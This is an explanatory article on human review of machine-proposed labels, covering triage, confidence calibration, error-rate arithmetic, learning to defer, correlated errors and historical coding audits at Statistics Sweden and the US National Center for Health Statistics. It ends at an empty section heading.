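# Human review of model-generated labels: staged approval, reviewer feedback and what the checks miss

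## How staged review of machine labels works

Many organisations sort large collections into fixed categories. A library attaches subject headings to articles, a statistical office turns job descriptions into occupation codes, and a video platform decides which uploads break its rules. Software now proposes many of these categories. A machine label is the category a model proposes for an item before any person has approved it. In staged review, a human reviewer must accept, change or reject that label before it is stored or used further. The appeal is mostly speed and cost. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance*, reported that a person at TikTok needs 35 to 80 seconds to label one short video, while the company's simplest labelling model needs under two seconds.

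Statistical offices divided labeling work between software and people decades before language models existed. An open survey question, such as what someone does for a living, produces thousands of free-text answers to sort. Traditionally, according to Schierholz, interviewers or clerks known as coders assigned each answer to a category. Lyberg and Dean (1992), in *Automated Coding of Survey Responses*, called this manual work "time-consuming, costly, and error-prone". By then the US Census Bureau had automated part of it. In the 1990 census, software coded 59% of the industry entries and 38% of the occupation entries, and clerks coded the rest, according to IPUMS's *Industry, Occupation, and Class of Worker*.

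Medical indexing made the same change more gradually. The US National Library of Medicine gives articles in MEDLINE, its database of biomedical literature, headings from a controlled vocabulary called MeSH. *Automated indexing in MEDLINE and the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), 2000–2025* (Giustini, Amar-Zifkin and colleagues, 2026) traces the history. From 2002, software recommended headings to human indexers, some of whom ignored the recommendations. In 2011 the software began producing the first set of headings for 14 journals, and people corrected its output. It has indexed every MEDLINE journal since April 2022 and has been a neural network since 2024.

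Language models then removed the need to build a separate system for each task, because a user can describe the categories in a prompt. They label well overall, but their performance varies by task. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) tested 2026 models on 18 labelling tasks. The best of them beat GPT-4's published 2023 scores on all but two tasks, but they did worse than a much older kind of model, trained on hand-labelled examples, on 9 of the 17 tasks where the two could be compared.

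### One recording, from suggestion to reuse

*GAZE* (Krishna, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a review system for long videos of everyday activity. The videos become training data for world models, which learn to predict how a physical scene unfolds. Before anyone trains on the videos, the system has to find private or sensitive material, such as a phone number read aloud forty minutes into an hour-long recording.

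The software cuts the recording into overlapping clips of about a minute and runs several detectors over them. One transcribes the speech and searches the transcript for names, addresses and numbers. It marks the phone number with a type, a start and end time, a proposed action (mute the sound) and a confidence score. Showing people a label that a machine has already filled in is called pre-annotation.

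A confidence score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, meant to show how likely a label is to be right. If the score is well calibrated, labels with a score of 0.9 are right nine times in ten. Many scores aren't well calibrated. Ibrahim and Zaki tested Jev, a commercial model built to return a probability for every option. On the median task, labels with a score of at least 0.9 were right 81.5% of the time. On a task about empathy in peer-support conversations, Jev gave 78% of the items a score that high, and only 38% of those labels were right. Language models' ratings of their own certainty have a similar weakness. *TRAE* (2026), which presents a system for labelling companies' environmental and social reporting, found that a single model's confidence was too high, and that confidence was much better calibrated when several models' answers agreed.

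Next, a rule routes the item. GAZE merges the output of all the detectors into one timeline, skips stretches that look empty or idle, and queues the flagged segments by priority. The phone number goes to a person, while ten minutes of an empty room may go unreviewed.

The reviewer opens the flag, reads the transcript, listens to a short excerpt, and then accepts, adjusts or overrides the proposal. Accepting mutes the number as proposed. Adjusting keeps the flag but moves its edges, for instance when the proposed mute ends before the last two digits. Overriding rejects the proposal and requires a reason, such as that the speaker was reading out a serial number. Unclear items can go to a second reviewer.

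In dependent verification, the reviewer sees the existing label while checking it. In independent verification, the reviewer labels the item without seeing the earlier label, and someone compares the two. *Project KALEIDOSCOPE* (Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach between these, used in a tool that evaluates public-sector AI applications. Reviewers see the machine's label but must pick an answer from the full list of options instead of clicking "approve". This was meant to make them think before agreeing, but whether it does is unknown, because the three-week pilot had eight users and no comparison group.

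GAZE then creates an audit record for each action, containing the time, the reviewer's identity, a digital fingerprint of the item, its state before and after, and a code for the reason. The exported files also include the model versions, thresholds and software build. MEDLINE records much less. According to the National Library of Medicine, a field reads "Automated" if software alone chose the headings and "Curated" if a person reviewed them, and is absent if people did all the indexing.

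A history of approvals is weak evidence that anyone looked carefully. A legal commentary on Mondaq notes that an approval record may show that someone approved an output without showing what information they had or whether they evaluated it independently. GAZE addresses this by sending a fixed share of accepted items to blind re-review, where a second person judges each item without seeing the earlier decision. Disagreements go to adjudication and lead to small changes in the thresholds for that type of flag. Blind re-review is probably the most useful part of the design, but it samples only accepted items, so it cannot catch a phone number that the detector never flagged.

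Finally, other people and systems reuse the stored label. GAZE exports the muted video and its labels for training. Elsewhere, the label might determine which articles a search returns or what happens to someone's post, or it might be used in a published statistic.

Krishna and colleagues mainly measured time, comparing the minutes reviewers spent on flagged segments with the full length of the recording. They found a saving of about 30% on videos of one to eight hours. On 15-minute clips the saving was slightly below zero because false alarms and pauses cancelled the gain. The paper also reports a five-minute saving on such clips, which is hard to reconcile with this result. The reduction of more than 80% in the abstract refers to material the software skips, not to the overall saving. The paper states that the system kept finding sensitive material but gives no figure, so its results don't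 show how many errors the reviewers missed.

### Approving everything, triage and spot checks

The strictest design sends every machine label to a person. In *AISPA* (2026), a project that audits the standing instructions companies write for their chatbots, a language model first marks passages of interest. Annotators then accept, reject or modify each mark. They can also add passages the model missed, because the screen shows the whole text alongside the marks. Reviewers who saw only the marked passages would not notice these omissions.

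Triage sends reviewers only some of the items, usually those on which the model is least confident. TikTok's system uses two thresholds on the predicted probability that a video breaks a rule. It stores "violation" above the upper threshold and "no violation" below the lower one, and people label everything in between. If the first person disagrees with the model, a second person joins and the majority decides. To set the thresholds for sexually suggestive videos, Chen and colleagues tried many pairs and kept those whose combined output was at least as accurate as labelling by human annotators alone, who also make many mistakes. The best pair let the model label 38.2% of the videos. Triage misses errors the model makes with high confidence, so a model that behaves as Jev did on the empathy task would have most of its mistakes stored without review.

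Disagreement between models can replace the confidence score as the signal that a label needs human review. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) describes a framework for historical documents in which two models read the same page. The system accepts matching answers automatically, and a person settles the conflicts. This works only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. At TikTok, Chen and colleagues decided against adding more models as voters because a second or third model usually gave the same label as the first.

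Spot checks happen after the labels are stored. MEDLINE's software indexes a new article within 24 hours, and people then review a subset, generally within two weeks, according to a public briefing by National Library of Medicine staff (2024). Curators originally scanned every machine-indexed record, according to the National Library of Medicine's *MEDLINE 2022 Initiative* (2021), and later concentrated on specific sets. People now review about a third of the records, mostly in areas such as clinical trials, genes and proteins. The library also reviews random sets. Targeted checks remove errors where staff expect them, but only a random sample can show how common errors are in the records that nobody targets. The library gained speed, since articles indexed by hand waited an average of 145 days in the 2021 fiscal year.

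Strictly speaking, spot checks are not approval, because users already have the label. Many systems mix the designs. TikTok, for example, samples its automatically accepted labels for quality checks at the same rate as human labels.

### Why the moment of the check matters

Approving labels before they are stored can stop a wrong one from having any effect. A later correction fixes the stored copy, but other things may already depend on the wrong label. In *Characterizing curation*, Garlock and Amar-Zifkin (2026) tracked label changes in PubMed, the public search service that includes MEDLINE. They downloaded all 25,439 records added over five days, then downloaded them again repeatedly. In 1,194 records, the indexing method changed from automated to curated or fully human. The headings changed in 23% of the 1,084 curated records and in all 110 fully human ones. Users see only a new modification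 date, so a researcher who searched before the change may have missed an article and has no notice to search again.

TikTok uses its stored labels to train the smaller models that screen videos on the live platform. Correcting a stored label doesn't change a model already trained on it until someone retrains that model. Chen and colleagues limit the damage from wrong labels by not using the labels directly for enforcement. A separate system with its own review and appeals decides whether to hide or remove a video.

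### Names for the errors, and a way to score them

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two mistakes reviewers can make. Undercorrection means leaving a wrong machine label unchanged. People do this often enough to defeat the purpose of many reviews. Giustini and colleagues report that MEDLINE's software put the heading Malus, the genus of apple trees, on 135 of 1,705 records in which "apple" was a figure of speech or part of a name. A reviewer who left that heading on an article about smartwatches would be undercorrecting. Overcorrection means changing a label that was right. The same reviewer, tired of seeing Malus wrongly applied, might remove it from a study of orchard pests.

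Anchoring and automation bias both push reviewers towards undercorrection. Anchoring is the pull of a first suggestion on a later judgment. For example, someone who would have rated an email 2 out of 5 for politeness might see the machine's 4 and settle on 3. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found this kind of drift towards the model's answers in an experiment with 410 annotators. Automation bias is relying too much on a machine's output, even against available evidence. For example, a reviewer might leave the heading Humans on an abstract that mentions only mice because the software is usually right. The EU's AI Act also uses the term. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, people who oversee high-risk systems should be able to stay aware of automation bias and to disregard, override or reverse an output.

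Researchers count errors by comparing machine labels with gold labels, which they treat as correct. Three specialists might produce gold labels by labeling the same 200 articles and settling every disagreement. Ordinary past labels are a poor substitute, because software can differ from them without being wrong. The National Library of Medicine asked indexers to re-examine 185 articles on which its software and the original human indexing differed. The indexers judged only 12% of the headings that the software had added to be real errors, and almost two thirds to be as good as the original indexing or better.

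The usual score is F1, which combines precision (the share of assigned labels that are right) and recall (the share of the labels due that the system found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores of all categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. If 90 of 100 articles are about humans and 10 are about animals, a model that always answers "human" is right 90% of the time. Its F1 is 0.95 for humans (precision 0.9, recall 1) and 0 for animals, which gives a macro-F1 of about 0.47. Tan and colleagues let a model score answers automatically only if its macro-F1 against human labels exceeds 0.5, so this model would fail despite its 90% accuracy.

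### What happens to a correction

The simplest use of a reviewer's correction is to fix the item itself. For example, a reviewer can remove the heading Malus (the apple genus) from an article about smartwatches, but the next article about smartwatches may get the same wrong heading.

A system can also use the correction for re-ranking, which means reordering the candidate labels or similar past cases before it shows or uses the best one. When a similar text arrives, the corrected smartwatch article moves to the top of the examples that the software consults. The model stays the same, so re-ranking can take effect at once and is easy to reverse, but testing is needed to show how much accuracy it adds.

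Retraining updates a model's weights using new labelled examples. TikTok, for example, retrains on labels corrected on appeal. Retraining also creates a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs shape the data it later learns from. Beck and colleagues warn that errors reviewers accept can become part of the next generation of models. Human labels can also become scarce. When MeSH gained new headings, the National Library of Medicine could not train its neural network to assign them, because its staff no longer indexed enough articles by hand to provide examples. It planned to assign the new headings with the older technique of word matching and hand-written rules.

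## Calculating how many wrong labels pass a review stage

Three numbers are enough to estimate how many errors survive a review. They are the model's error rate (*e*), the share of wrong labels that reviewers put right (*c*, the catch rate) and the share of right labels that reviewers change to wrong ones (*s*, the spoil rate). Reviewers leave some of the model's errors in place and add new errors of their own:

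outgoing error rate = *e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *s*

Suppose a model labels 10,000 articles and gets 1,000 wrong. Reviewers check every label, correct 50% of the wrong ones and mistakenly change 2% of the right ones. They miss 500 errors and introduce 180 among the 9,000 labels that were right, so 680 remain and the error rate falls from 10% to 6.8%. Even at a 2% rate, the errors reviewers introduce make up more than a quarter of those remaining, because the model got nine times as many labels right as wrong.

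Review improves the labels only when corrections outnumber spoiled labels, which happens when *e* is greater than *s* / (*c* + *s*). With these rates, the break-even point is 0.02 / 0.52, or about 3.8%. If the model had made only 300 errors, the same reviewers would have missed 150 of them and spoiled 194 correct labels, increasing the number of wrong labels from 300 to 344.

These rates are invented, and real rates can be much less favourable. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked AI ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of correct ratings. If reviewers with those rates fixed every error they caught and acted on every false alarm, review would add more errors than it removed for any model with an error rate below about 18.5%.

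### Why the better coders should code

Statistical offices did this arithmetic when people assigned the codes. At Statistics Sweden, clerks called verifiers checked other clerks' codes by dependent verification. *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden* (Lyberg, 1986) gives the example of an office where half the clerks make errors on 10% of items and the other half on 20%, and either group catches half the errors when verifying. Offices usually had the weaker clerks code and the better ones verify, which leaves errors on 10% of items. If the groups swap jobs, errors remain on 5%. Lyberg therefore wanted the better clerks to code. Planners suggested this for the 1965 and 1970 Swedish censuses, but he reported "a psychological resistance among management".

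In staged review, the quality of the model's labels therefore matters at least as much as the skill of the reviewers. If the model gets 20% of labels wrong and reviewers catch half of those errors, halving the model's error rate has the same effect as raising the catch rate to 75%.

Lyberg's example assumes that every verifier catches the same share of errors. If the weaker clerks caught 50% and the better ones 80%, the usual arrangement would leave fewer codes wrong, 4% against 5%. The catch rate also differed considerably between tasks in a study Lyberg described, though he considered it "rather stable". Three skilled coders independently recoded a sample of 1965 census forms, and the code that most of them chose counted as correct. For each person's relationship to the head of the household, verifiers had cut the errors from 19 to 9 in 1,147 cases, or by 53%. For the person's industry,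 which needed a three-digit code, they had cut them from 80 to 53 in 548 cases, or by 34%. At a 34% catch rate, a 20% error rate falls to about 13%, not 10%. Some of the difference between tasks may come from doubtful gold labels, since one of the three skilled coders sometimes agreed with the code that counted as wrong.

The catch rate may also fall as errors become rarer. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mostly in visual search. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer. Training does not remove the effect. *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* found that clinicians missed cancers when 1% of the mammograms showed cancer but found the same cancers when 50% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with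 probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn and cites evidence of it among airport screeners.

Checking a label is a different task from searching an X-ray, so the size of the effect may differ. If the effect carries over, better models will bring smaller gains than the formula predicts. Suppose a new model cuts the error rate from 10% to 2%, and the catch rate drops from 50% to 30% because reviewers now see so few mistakes. Ignoring spoiled labels, 1.4% of the labels stay wrong, compared with 1% if the catch rate had stayed at 50%.

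Reviewers may also check less carefully when they expect few errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, but not on people. The model could check a draft by looking up lines of a company's financial statement, and it made about 2.2 more lookups each time the stated error rate rose by a factor of 2.7.

Fatigue has a similar effect. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, simulated reviewers whose accuracy rises during a warm-up and then declines with every item they handle, in one version from a peak of 95% towards 50%. A system that accounted for this decline when assigning items was more accurate than systems that assumed constant reviewer accuracy. The simulation used a formula for fatigue, so it doesn't show how fast real reviewers tire.

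### Triage on the same 10,000 articles

Now suppose the model keeps its own label on the 8,000 articles where its confidence is highest, and reviewers check the other 2,000. Suppose also that the confidence scores are informative, so only 240 of the 1,000 wrong labels are among the 8,000. The reviewers have the same catch and spoil rates as before.

| | Review of everything | Triage |
|---|---|---|
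| Labels that reviewers check | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrong labels stored without any check | 0 | 240 |
| Wrong labels that reviewers miss | 500 | 380 |
| Right labels that reviewers spoil | 180 | 25 |
| Errors remaining | 680 | 645 |

Triage leaves slightly fewer errors than reviewing every label, with a fifth of the work. Only 3% of the 8,000 labels it leaves unreviewed are wrong, which is below the break-even point of 3.8%, so reviewing them would fix 120 errors but introduce 155 new ones.

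The disadvantage is that nobody saw 240 of the remaining errors, so reviewers' corrections cannot reveal them. Raising the confidence threshold would send some of them to reviewers, but the errors the model was most confident in would be the last ones sent. Estimating how many there are requires checking a random sample of the accepted labels. A sample of 400 would be expected to contain 12 errors, which would put the total for the 8,000 between about 105 and 375. The people who check the sample need to label it independently and carefully, because ordinary reviewers, with the rates above, would miss 6 of the 12 errors and wrongly change about 8 correct labels. They would count 14 errors, which would be close to 12 only by chance.

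In practice, triage can work well when the model flags few correct labels. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) audited FOLIO, a test set that pairs English sentences with translations into formal logic, and found that 117 of 275 translations were wrong. Language models then flagged doubtful translations and proposed replacements. One model flagged only about 3% of the correct translations. The data reached 90% accuracy after people had reviewed fewer than 20% of the items, while review in no particular order needed over 76%. Reaching 90% takes about 90 corrections, and people who review fewer than 55 items can't make that many, so the models' rewrites must have supplied many of them.

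### Choosing which labels a person should see

The theory of triage began with classifiers that can leave items unlabelled. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rule for doing this, now called the reject option. The classifier labels an item if its most likely category has a probability above a threshold, and otherwise rejects it. The costs of errors and rejections determine the threshold. If a wrong label costs £5 and a review costs £0.50, storing a label that has a probability *p* of being right costs (1 − *p*) × £5 on average. This is more than £0.50 when *p* is below 0.9, so those labels should go to a person.

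Chow also found that the error rate can be calculated from the share of items rejected at each threshold. In principle, an office could use this to work out how many of its stored labels are wrong without any gold labels, but only if the probabilities are exact.

The rule assumes that a reviewer solves the problem every time for a fixed price. If the reviewer makes mistakes, the expected gain from checking a label is the chance of fixing an error minus the chance of spoiling a good label, or (1 − *p*) × *c* − *p* × *s*, where *p* is the probability that the label is already correct, *c* is the reviewer's catch rate and *s* is the spoil rate. With a 50% catch rate and a 2% spoil rate, this gain is worth the 50 pence price of a check only when *p* is below about 0.77. A worse reviewer should therefore see fewer items. When *p* is between 0.77 and 0.9, the rule still calls for a check, but the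 check costs more than it saves.

The reviewer's skill also varies from item to item. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced learning to defer, in which the system learns when to pass an item to a person by taking into account how well that person would do on it. The system's total loss is the model's loss on the items it keeps plus the reviewer's loss on the items it passes on. The reject option is the special case in which the reviewer's loss is the same on every item. In the paper's example, a model is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. Under the reject option, it would send these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should decide even though its confidence is low.

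Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that the most accurate system sends an item to the expert exactly when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. If the model's best label has a 60% chance of being right and the expert has a 50% chance, the model keeps the item, even though 60% is low. If the model's chance is 85% and the expert's is 95%, the item goes to the expert. To learn this rule, the system needs examples of the expert's past decisions together with the correct answers.

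Mozannar and Sontag also trained the classifier and the deferral rule together, so that the model could specialise in items the expert finds hard. They tested this on small photographs, using labels from crowd workers to simulate an expert who was right 95.2% of the time. The joint system was right on 96.3% of the images, against 95.1% for a method that trained the model separately and then compared the two confidence estimates. But the joint system sent 48% of the images to the expert, while the other method sent only about 21%.

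Deferral can also widen the gap in errors between groups, even when the reviewer is equally accurate for each group. In a test on tweets, the simulated reviewer was right 90% of the time whether or not the tweet was in African-American English. The classifier alone wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English as hateful or offensive more often than other tweets, with a gap of 0.226 between the false-positive rates. When the method that compares confidence estimates chose which tweets to defer, the gap in the combined system rose to 0.449.

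Both papers assume that the expert judges the item without seeing the model's label. In staged review the expert does see the label, and because of anchoring, the expert's unaided accuracy may be a poor guide to how accurate the review will be. Some systems assume that reviewers are right. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026), which describes a system that routes product labels for an online retailer, treats human review as ground truth, although it notes that human labels can be inconsistent, especially under subjective rules.

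Reviewing an item that is probably wrong is a poor use of time if the reviewer can't fix it. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) proposes ordering items by the chance of error, whether a reviewer can do anything about it, how much harm the error would do and how much effort the check takes. The evidence for this is modest. With enough reviewer time for 20% of the items, this ranking and a ranking by risk alone reduced exposure to wrong answers by nearly the same amount. The four-factor ranking did better on another measure, but that result depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which kinds of error reviewers can act on.

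### When confidence scores mislead

The triage example assumes that the 8,000 accepted labels contain only 240 errors. If the model is overconfident and they contain 480, the total number of errors left after triage rises to about 770, more than the 680 left by full review. Triage beats full review only while fewer than about 308 of the accepted labels are wrong, or 3.8%, which is the same break-even point as before.

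Many models would not meet this standard even at a threshold of 0.9. Jev's labels fell far short of it, and the same threshold has very different effects in other models. On the median task in Ibrahim and Zaki's tests, Claude Fable 5.1 gave a score that high to 19% of the items, and 95% of those labels were right. GPT-5.6 Luna gave one to 86% of the items, and 64% of those labels were right. Even for a single model, accuracy on one task is a poor guide to accuracy on the next. Jev's confident labels were right 97.5% of the time for figurative language and 61% of the time for predicting toxic conversations. Ibrahim and Zaki recommend testing the scores on a small set of gold labels for each concept before trusting any threshold.

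Training on machine labels may make the problem worse. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) trained hate-speech classifiers for TikTok on labels from language models or from people. The classifiers trained on model labels were more confident when they were wrong, and 11% to 39% of their errors had a confidence above 0.9. A system that accepted every label above that score would store those errors without review.

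*Confidently Wrong* (2026) measured how well triage finds confident wrong answers to financial questions. When reviewers could check 20% of the answers, methods based on the model's output sent them 7% to 25% of these errors, compared with about 20% if answers were chosen at random. Probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, found 26% to 40%, so even the best method missed most of these errors.

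A badly calibrated confidence score can still be useful for auditing. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) describes stratified auditing, in which people check a sample from each confidence band and weight each band's results by its size. On two large sets of exam-style questions, this estimated the models' overall accuracy with little bias, although the confidence scores were badly calibrated.

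### When reviewers cannot keep up

A threshold sets how unsure the model must be before a person checks an item, but it doesn't set how many items arrive for review. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) calculates tomorrow's backlog as today's backlog plus the review time that new items need, minus the time reviewers have, with a minimum of zero. Suppose 2,000 items a day need a minute each, and four reviewers work eight hours a day. The reviewers have only 1,920 minutes, so the backlog grows by 80 minutes a day. After 25 working days it exceeds a full day's work for the whole team. If the team responds by checking faster, the catch rate will probably fall without anyone recording the change. The paper proposes capping the work that enters the queue, so that when there is too much, the team has to decide openly which items to review.

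Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, worked out how the threshold should change with the length of the queue. Sending an item to a reviewer carries a direct penalty and also makes later items wait, so the system should send it only when the expected penalty for a wrong answer is higher than both combined. For example, if a wrong answer has a penalty of 10 and sending an item to a short queue has a total penalty of 1, every item with less than a 90% chance of being right should go to a reviewer. If a backlog raises the total penalty for sending an item to 4, only items below 60% should go. When the queue is full, the model has to answer everything itself.

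The system also has to estimate how accurate the model is at each confidence level, and it can do so only from items that people review. If the model is right 70% of the time at some level, the first five reviewed items will all be right about one time in six. A system that relies on those five results may then accept every later item at that level without review, and so get no feedback showing that 30% are wrong. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy until enough reviews have come in. In their tests on mathematics and medical questions, taking account of the queue made no difference when reviewers kept pace, but became important once items piled up. They assume that reviewers always give the correct answer, so the method does not account for errors that reviewers miss.

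### When reviewer and model make the same mistakes

The benefit of a second check depends on whether the two checkers miss different errors. Mammography and baggage screening often use two inspectors because, as *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* puts it, "four eyes presumably see more than two".

In the earlier example, 1,000 of the 10,000 articles had wrong machine labels. A reviewer now labels every article independently and is also wrong on 1,000. The table compares a case where the two sets of errors are unrelated with one where they overlap heavily.

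| | Unrelated errors: reviewer right | Unrelated errors: reviewer wrong | Shared errors: reviewer right | Shared errors: reviewer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 8,100 | 900 | 8,600 | 400 |
| Model wrong | 900 | 100 | 400 | 600 |

The reviewer is right 90% of the time in both cases, but has the right answer for 900 of the model's 1,000 mistakes when the reviewer's errors are unrelated to the model's, and for only 400 when the errors are shared. The catch rate depends on how accurate the reviewer is on the items the model gets wrong, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to it.

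If there are more than two categories, some of the items that both get wrong will show up as disagreements, because the two may choose different wrong labels. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. On a set of four-option questions answered by 71 models, this happened about 60% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. At that rate, 360 of the 600 shared errors in the table would look like agreement and pass. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them, so a second strong model may be a weaker check than its accuracy suggests. Models of different kinds can differ more. On a task about features of Indian English, Ibrahim and Zaki found that only Jev was right on 106 of 266 items,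 and only the best language model was right on 40.

People and models may also share errors simply because the categories are unclear. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) assumes that errors from a task's own ambiguity will recur in both human and machine labels, and estimates them from the systematic errors of a separate pair of annotators. The assumption is plausible. Lyberg reported that only about 24% of the industry-coding errors in a Swedish labour survey were entirely the coder's fault, and most came from the code list or the aids for using it. A second coder with the same list would probably make errors in the same places. Still, shared mistakes need not be common. In a series of tests Lyberg cites, the occupation code that human coders agreed on was wrong in only 0.7% to 1.8% of cases.

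Shared difficulty also limits how many errors repeated review can catch. Suppose half of the model's 1,000 errors are easy, and reviewers catch 90% of those, while the other half are hard, and reviewers catch 10%. The average catch rate is 50%, so a first review leaves 500 errors. If the catch rate stayed at 50%, a second review would leave 250. But 450 of the 500 remaining errors are hard, so the second review leaves 410. Each further review of the same kind would catch fewer errors than the one before.

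Using different checkers catches more errors than repeating the same one, but some errors can still get past all of them. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and all of them together caught 93. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which would also accumulate as systems are added, so the spoil rate of the pooled check is unknown. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information from a paper.

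## Audits that compare reviewed labels with expert labels

An office can use the outgoing-error formula only if it knows how many errors its reviewers catch and how many they add. To find out, it can have experts relabel a sample, then compare their labels with the reviewed ones. Statistical offices ran such audits on census forms and death certificates decades before language models existed. The results depended heavily on whether the auditor could see the label being checked.

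### Verification at Statistics Sweden

Statistics Sweden planned its 1965 census with dependent verification and considered no alternative. In this method, the verifier sees the assigned code and writes something only when it looks wrong, so the work is quick, cheap and easy to fit into production. Independent verification needs a second full coding, a comparison and a decision about each mismatch. It also delays feedback, so an office may take longer to notice that a coder's work is getting worse.

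Results from the US Census Bureau led the Swedish office to doubt its method. In 1967 it ran the test that found the catch rates of 53% for household relationship and 34% for industry. Staff sampled forms that had already been verified, from parts of the census covering about 70% of the population. The three skilled coders recoded four variables on each form, and an expert settled the cases where no two of them agreed.

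The office concluded from its evaluations that, as a rule of thumb, verification leaves about half of the wrong codes unchanged, whoever does the checking. Some codes were hard for anyone to assign, and even the three skilled coders reached full agreement on only 86% of the industry cases. Verification cost more than 20% as much as the original coding. The office still thought it worthwhile, partly because people code more carefully when they know someone checks them. The study could not measure that benefit because all the coders worked under some form of verification.

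Statistics Sweden later moved mostly to independent verification, which has two common forms. In two-way independent coding, a second person codes the item from scratch, matching codes are accepted, and an adjudicator resolves any mismatches. In three-way independent coding, three people code the item separately and the majority's code counts as right.

Majority voting works best when the coders are about equally good. Suppose the instructions for coding death certificates assign code 111 to diagnosis X, but a later instruction changes the code to 123 if diagnosis Y is also present. If a certificate lists both diagnoses, two coders who stop at the earlier instruction will outvote one who reads on, and the office will record an error against the coder who was right.

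### Six coders for each death certificate

*A Methodological Study of Quality Control Procedures for Mortality Medical Coding* (Harris and French, 1980) compared these methods on the same records. The US National Center for Health Statistics processed almost two million death records a year. Its coders gave each medical condition on a certificate a number from the International Classification of Diseases, working in lots of 2,000 to 4,000 certificates. After the production coder finished a lot, two other coders independently coded a 10% sample of it. If the majority vote put the production coder's error rate above 5%, someone recoded the whole lot.

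Harris and French took 30 of the 472 lots that went through this process between July 1974 and March 1975. The samples from these lots contained 8,973 certificates with about 28,000 codes. Three people had already coded each certificate, and the study added three more:

- a dependent verifier, who saw the production coder's work;
- an expert who saw the work of the production coder and one other coder, and so could stand in for an adjudicator;
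- an expert who saw only the certificate.

Harris and French treated the expert who saw only the certificate as the best measure of the truth. She initially disagreed with 5.37% of the production coder's codes. They then removed 303 of these disagreements, which they attributed to the expert's own mistakes. This left 1,180 errors, or 4.27% of the codes, but they could not check how accurate the adjustment was.

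| Method | Estimated error rate of the production coder |
|---|---|
| Independent expert, adjusted for her own errors | 4.27% |
| Three-way independent coding | 3.75% |
| Dependent verification | 3.67% |
| Two-way independent coding with an adjudicator | 3.05% |

Before a further adjustment, the dependent verifiers had put the error rate at 4.24%, almost exactly the best estimate. This was a coincidence, because they marked 357 correct codes as wrong, which nearly offset the 369 errors they missed. They found the other 811 of the 1,180 errors, or 69%, but if the Center had put their codes in its files, the number of errors would have fallen by only 38%, to about 726.

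The adjustment to 3.67% allows for a mistake in the study's design. In normal work, a verifier could change an ambiguous code without charging the production coder with an error. The study's verifiers had to enter a single set of codes, and any difference from the production coder's codes counted as an error. Harris and French noticed this only after the fieldwork. They used the experts' judgments of which codes were ambiguous to estimate that 156 of the errors would not normally have been charged.

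They also doubted that dependent verification would work as well in practice. Their verifiers were ten of the best coders in the unit, who knew that they were on a special project and that others would review their decisions, and who had no time pressure. When the Center had last used dependent verification, for the 1973 records, almost nobody reviewed the verifiers' work, and coders could earn large cash awards for volume. A verifier who agreed with a record had nothing to retype. In earlier studies, dependent verifiers had missed 30% to 70% of errors, depending on the difficulty of the task, and had introduced hardly any new ones.

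The Center's own figures support this doubt. Dependent verification gave an error rate of 2.5% for the 1973 records, and three-way coding gave 3.2% for the 1974 records, with virtually the same staff and instructions. It is more likely that the dependent verifiers overlooked errors than that coding got that much worse in a year.

Harris and French thought the good conditions would be hard to keep up. An office usually chooses dependent verification to save time, which discourages unhurried checking. Its best coders are more useful coding than verifying. Someone also has to review the verifiers, which uses up much of the time saved.

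Two-way coding gave the lowest estimate because the adjudicator saw only disagreements. The production coder and the other coder agreed on 25,897 of 27,952 codes. The adjudicator reviewed the remaining 2,055 and attributed 852 errors to the production coder. She never saw the cases where both coders made the same mistake. Even if she was right about all 852, this method found only 72% of the errors.

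Three-way coding did better, but its majority was less reliable when the vote was split. When at least two of the three coders agreed, their code was right about 98% of the time, but most of those votes were unanimous. When the vote was two to one, the independent expert accepted the majority's code in about 80% of cases and the outvoted code in 23%, including about 6% where she accepted both. The majority was even less reliable when two weaker coders outvoted a good one, and the expert accepted only the good coder's code in 27% of those cases. When all three disagreed, the rules counted an error against each of them, although the expert accepted at least one of their codes 90% of the time.

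The experts could enter several acceptable sets of codes when a certificate had no single right answer. At least one expert entered several sets for 684 certificates, but both did for only 114 of these, so the experts often disagreed about which certificates were ambiguous.

The same six people took turns in the two expert roles, and each had a lower measured error rate when she could see other coders' work. The average was 0.56%, compared with 1.26% when she worked from the certificate alone. The difference may have little to do with skill, because when the two experts differed, the votes of the other four coders decided who was right, and the expert who could see earlier codes had seen the work of two of those four. Gold labels can have the same problem if the experts who make them see the labels being tested.

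### Software against expert codes

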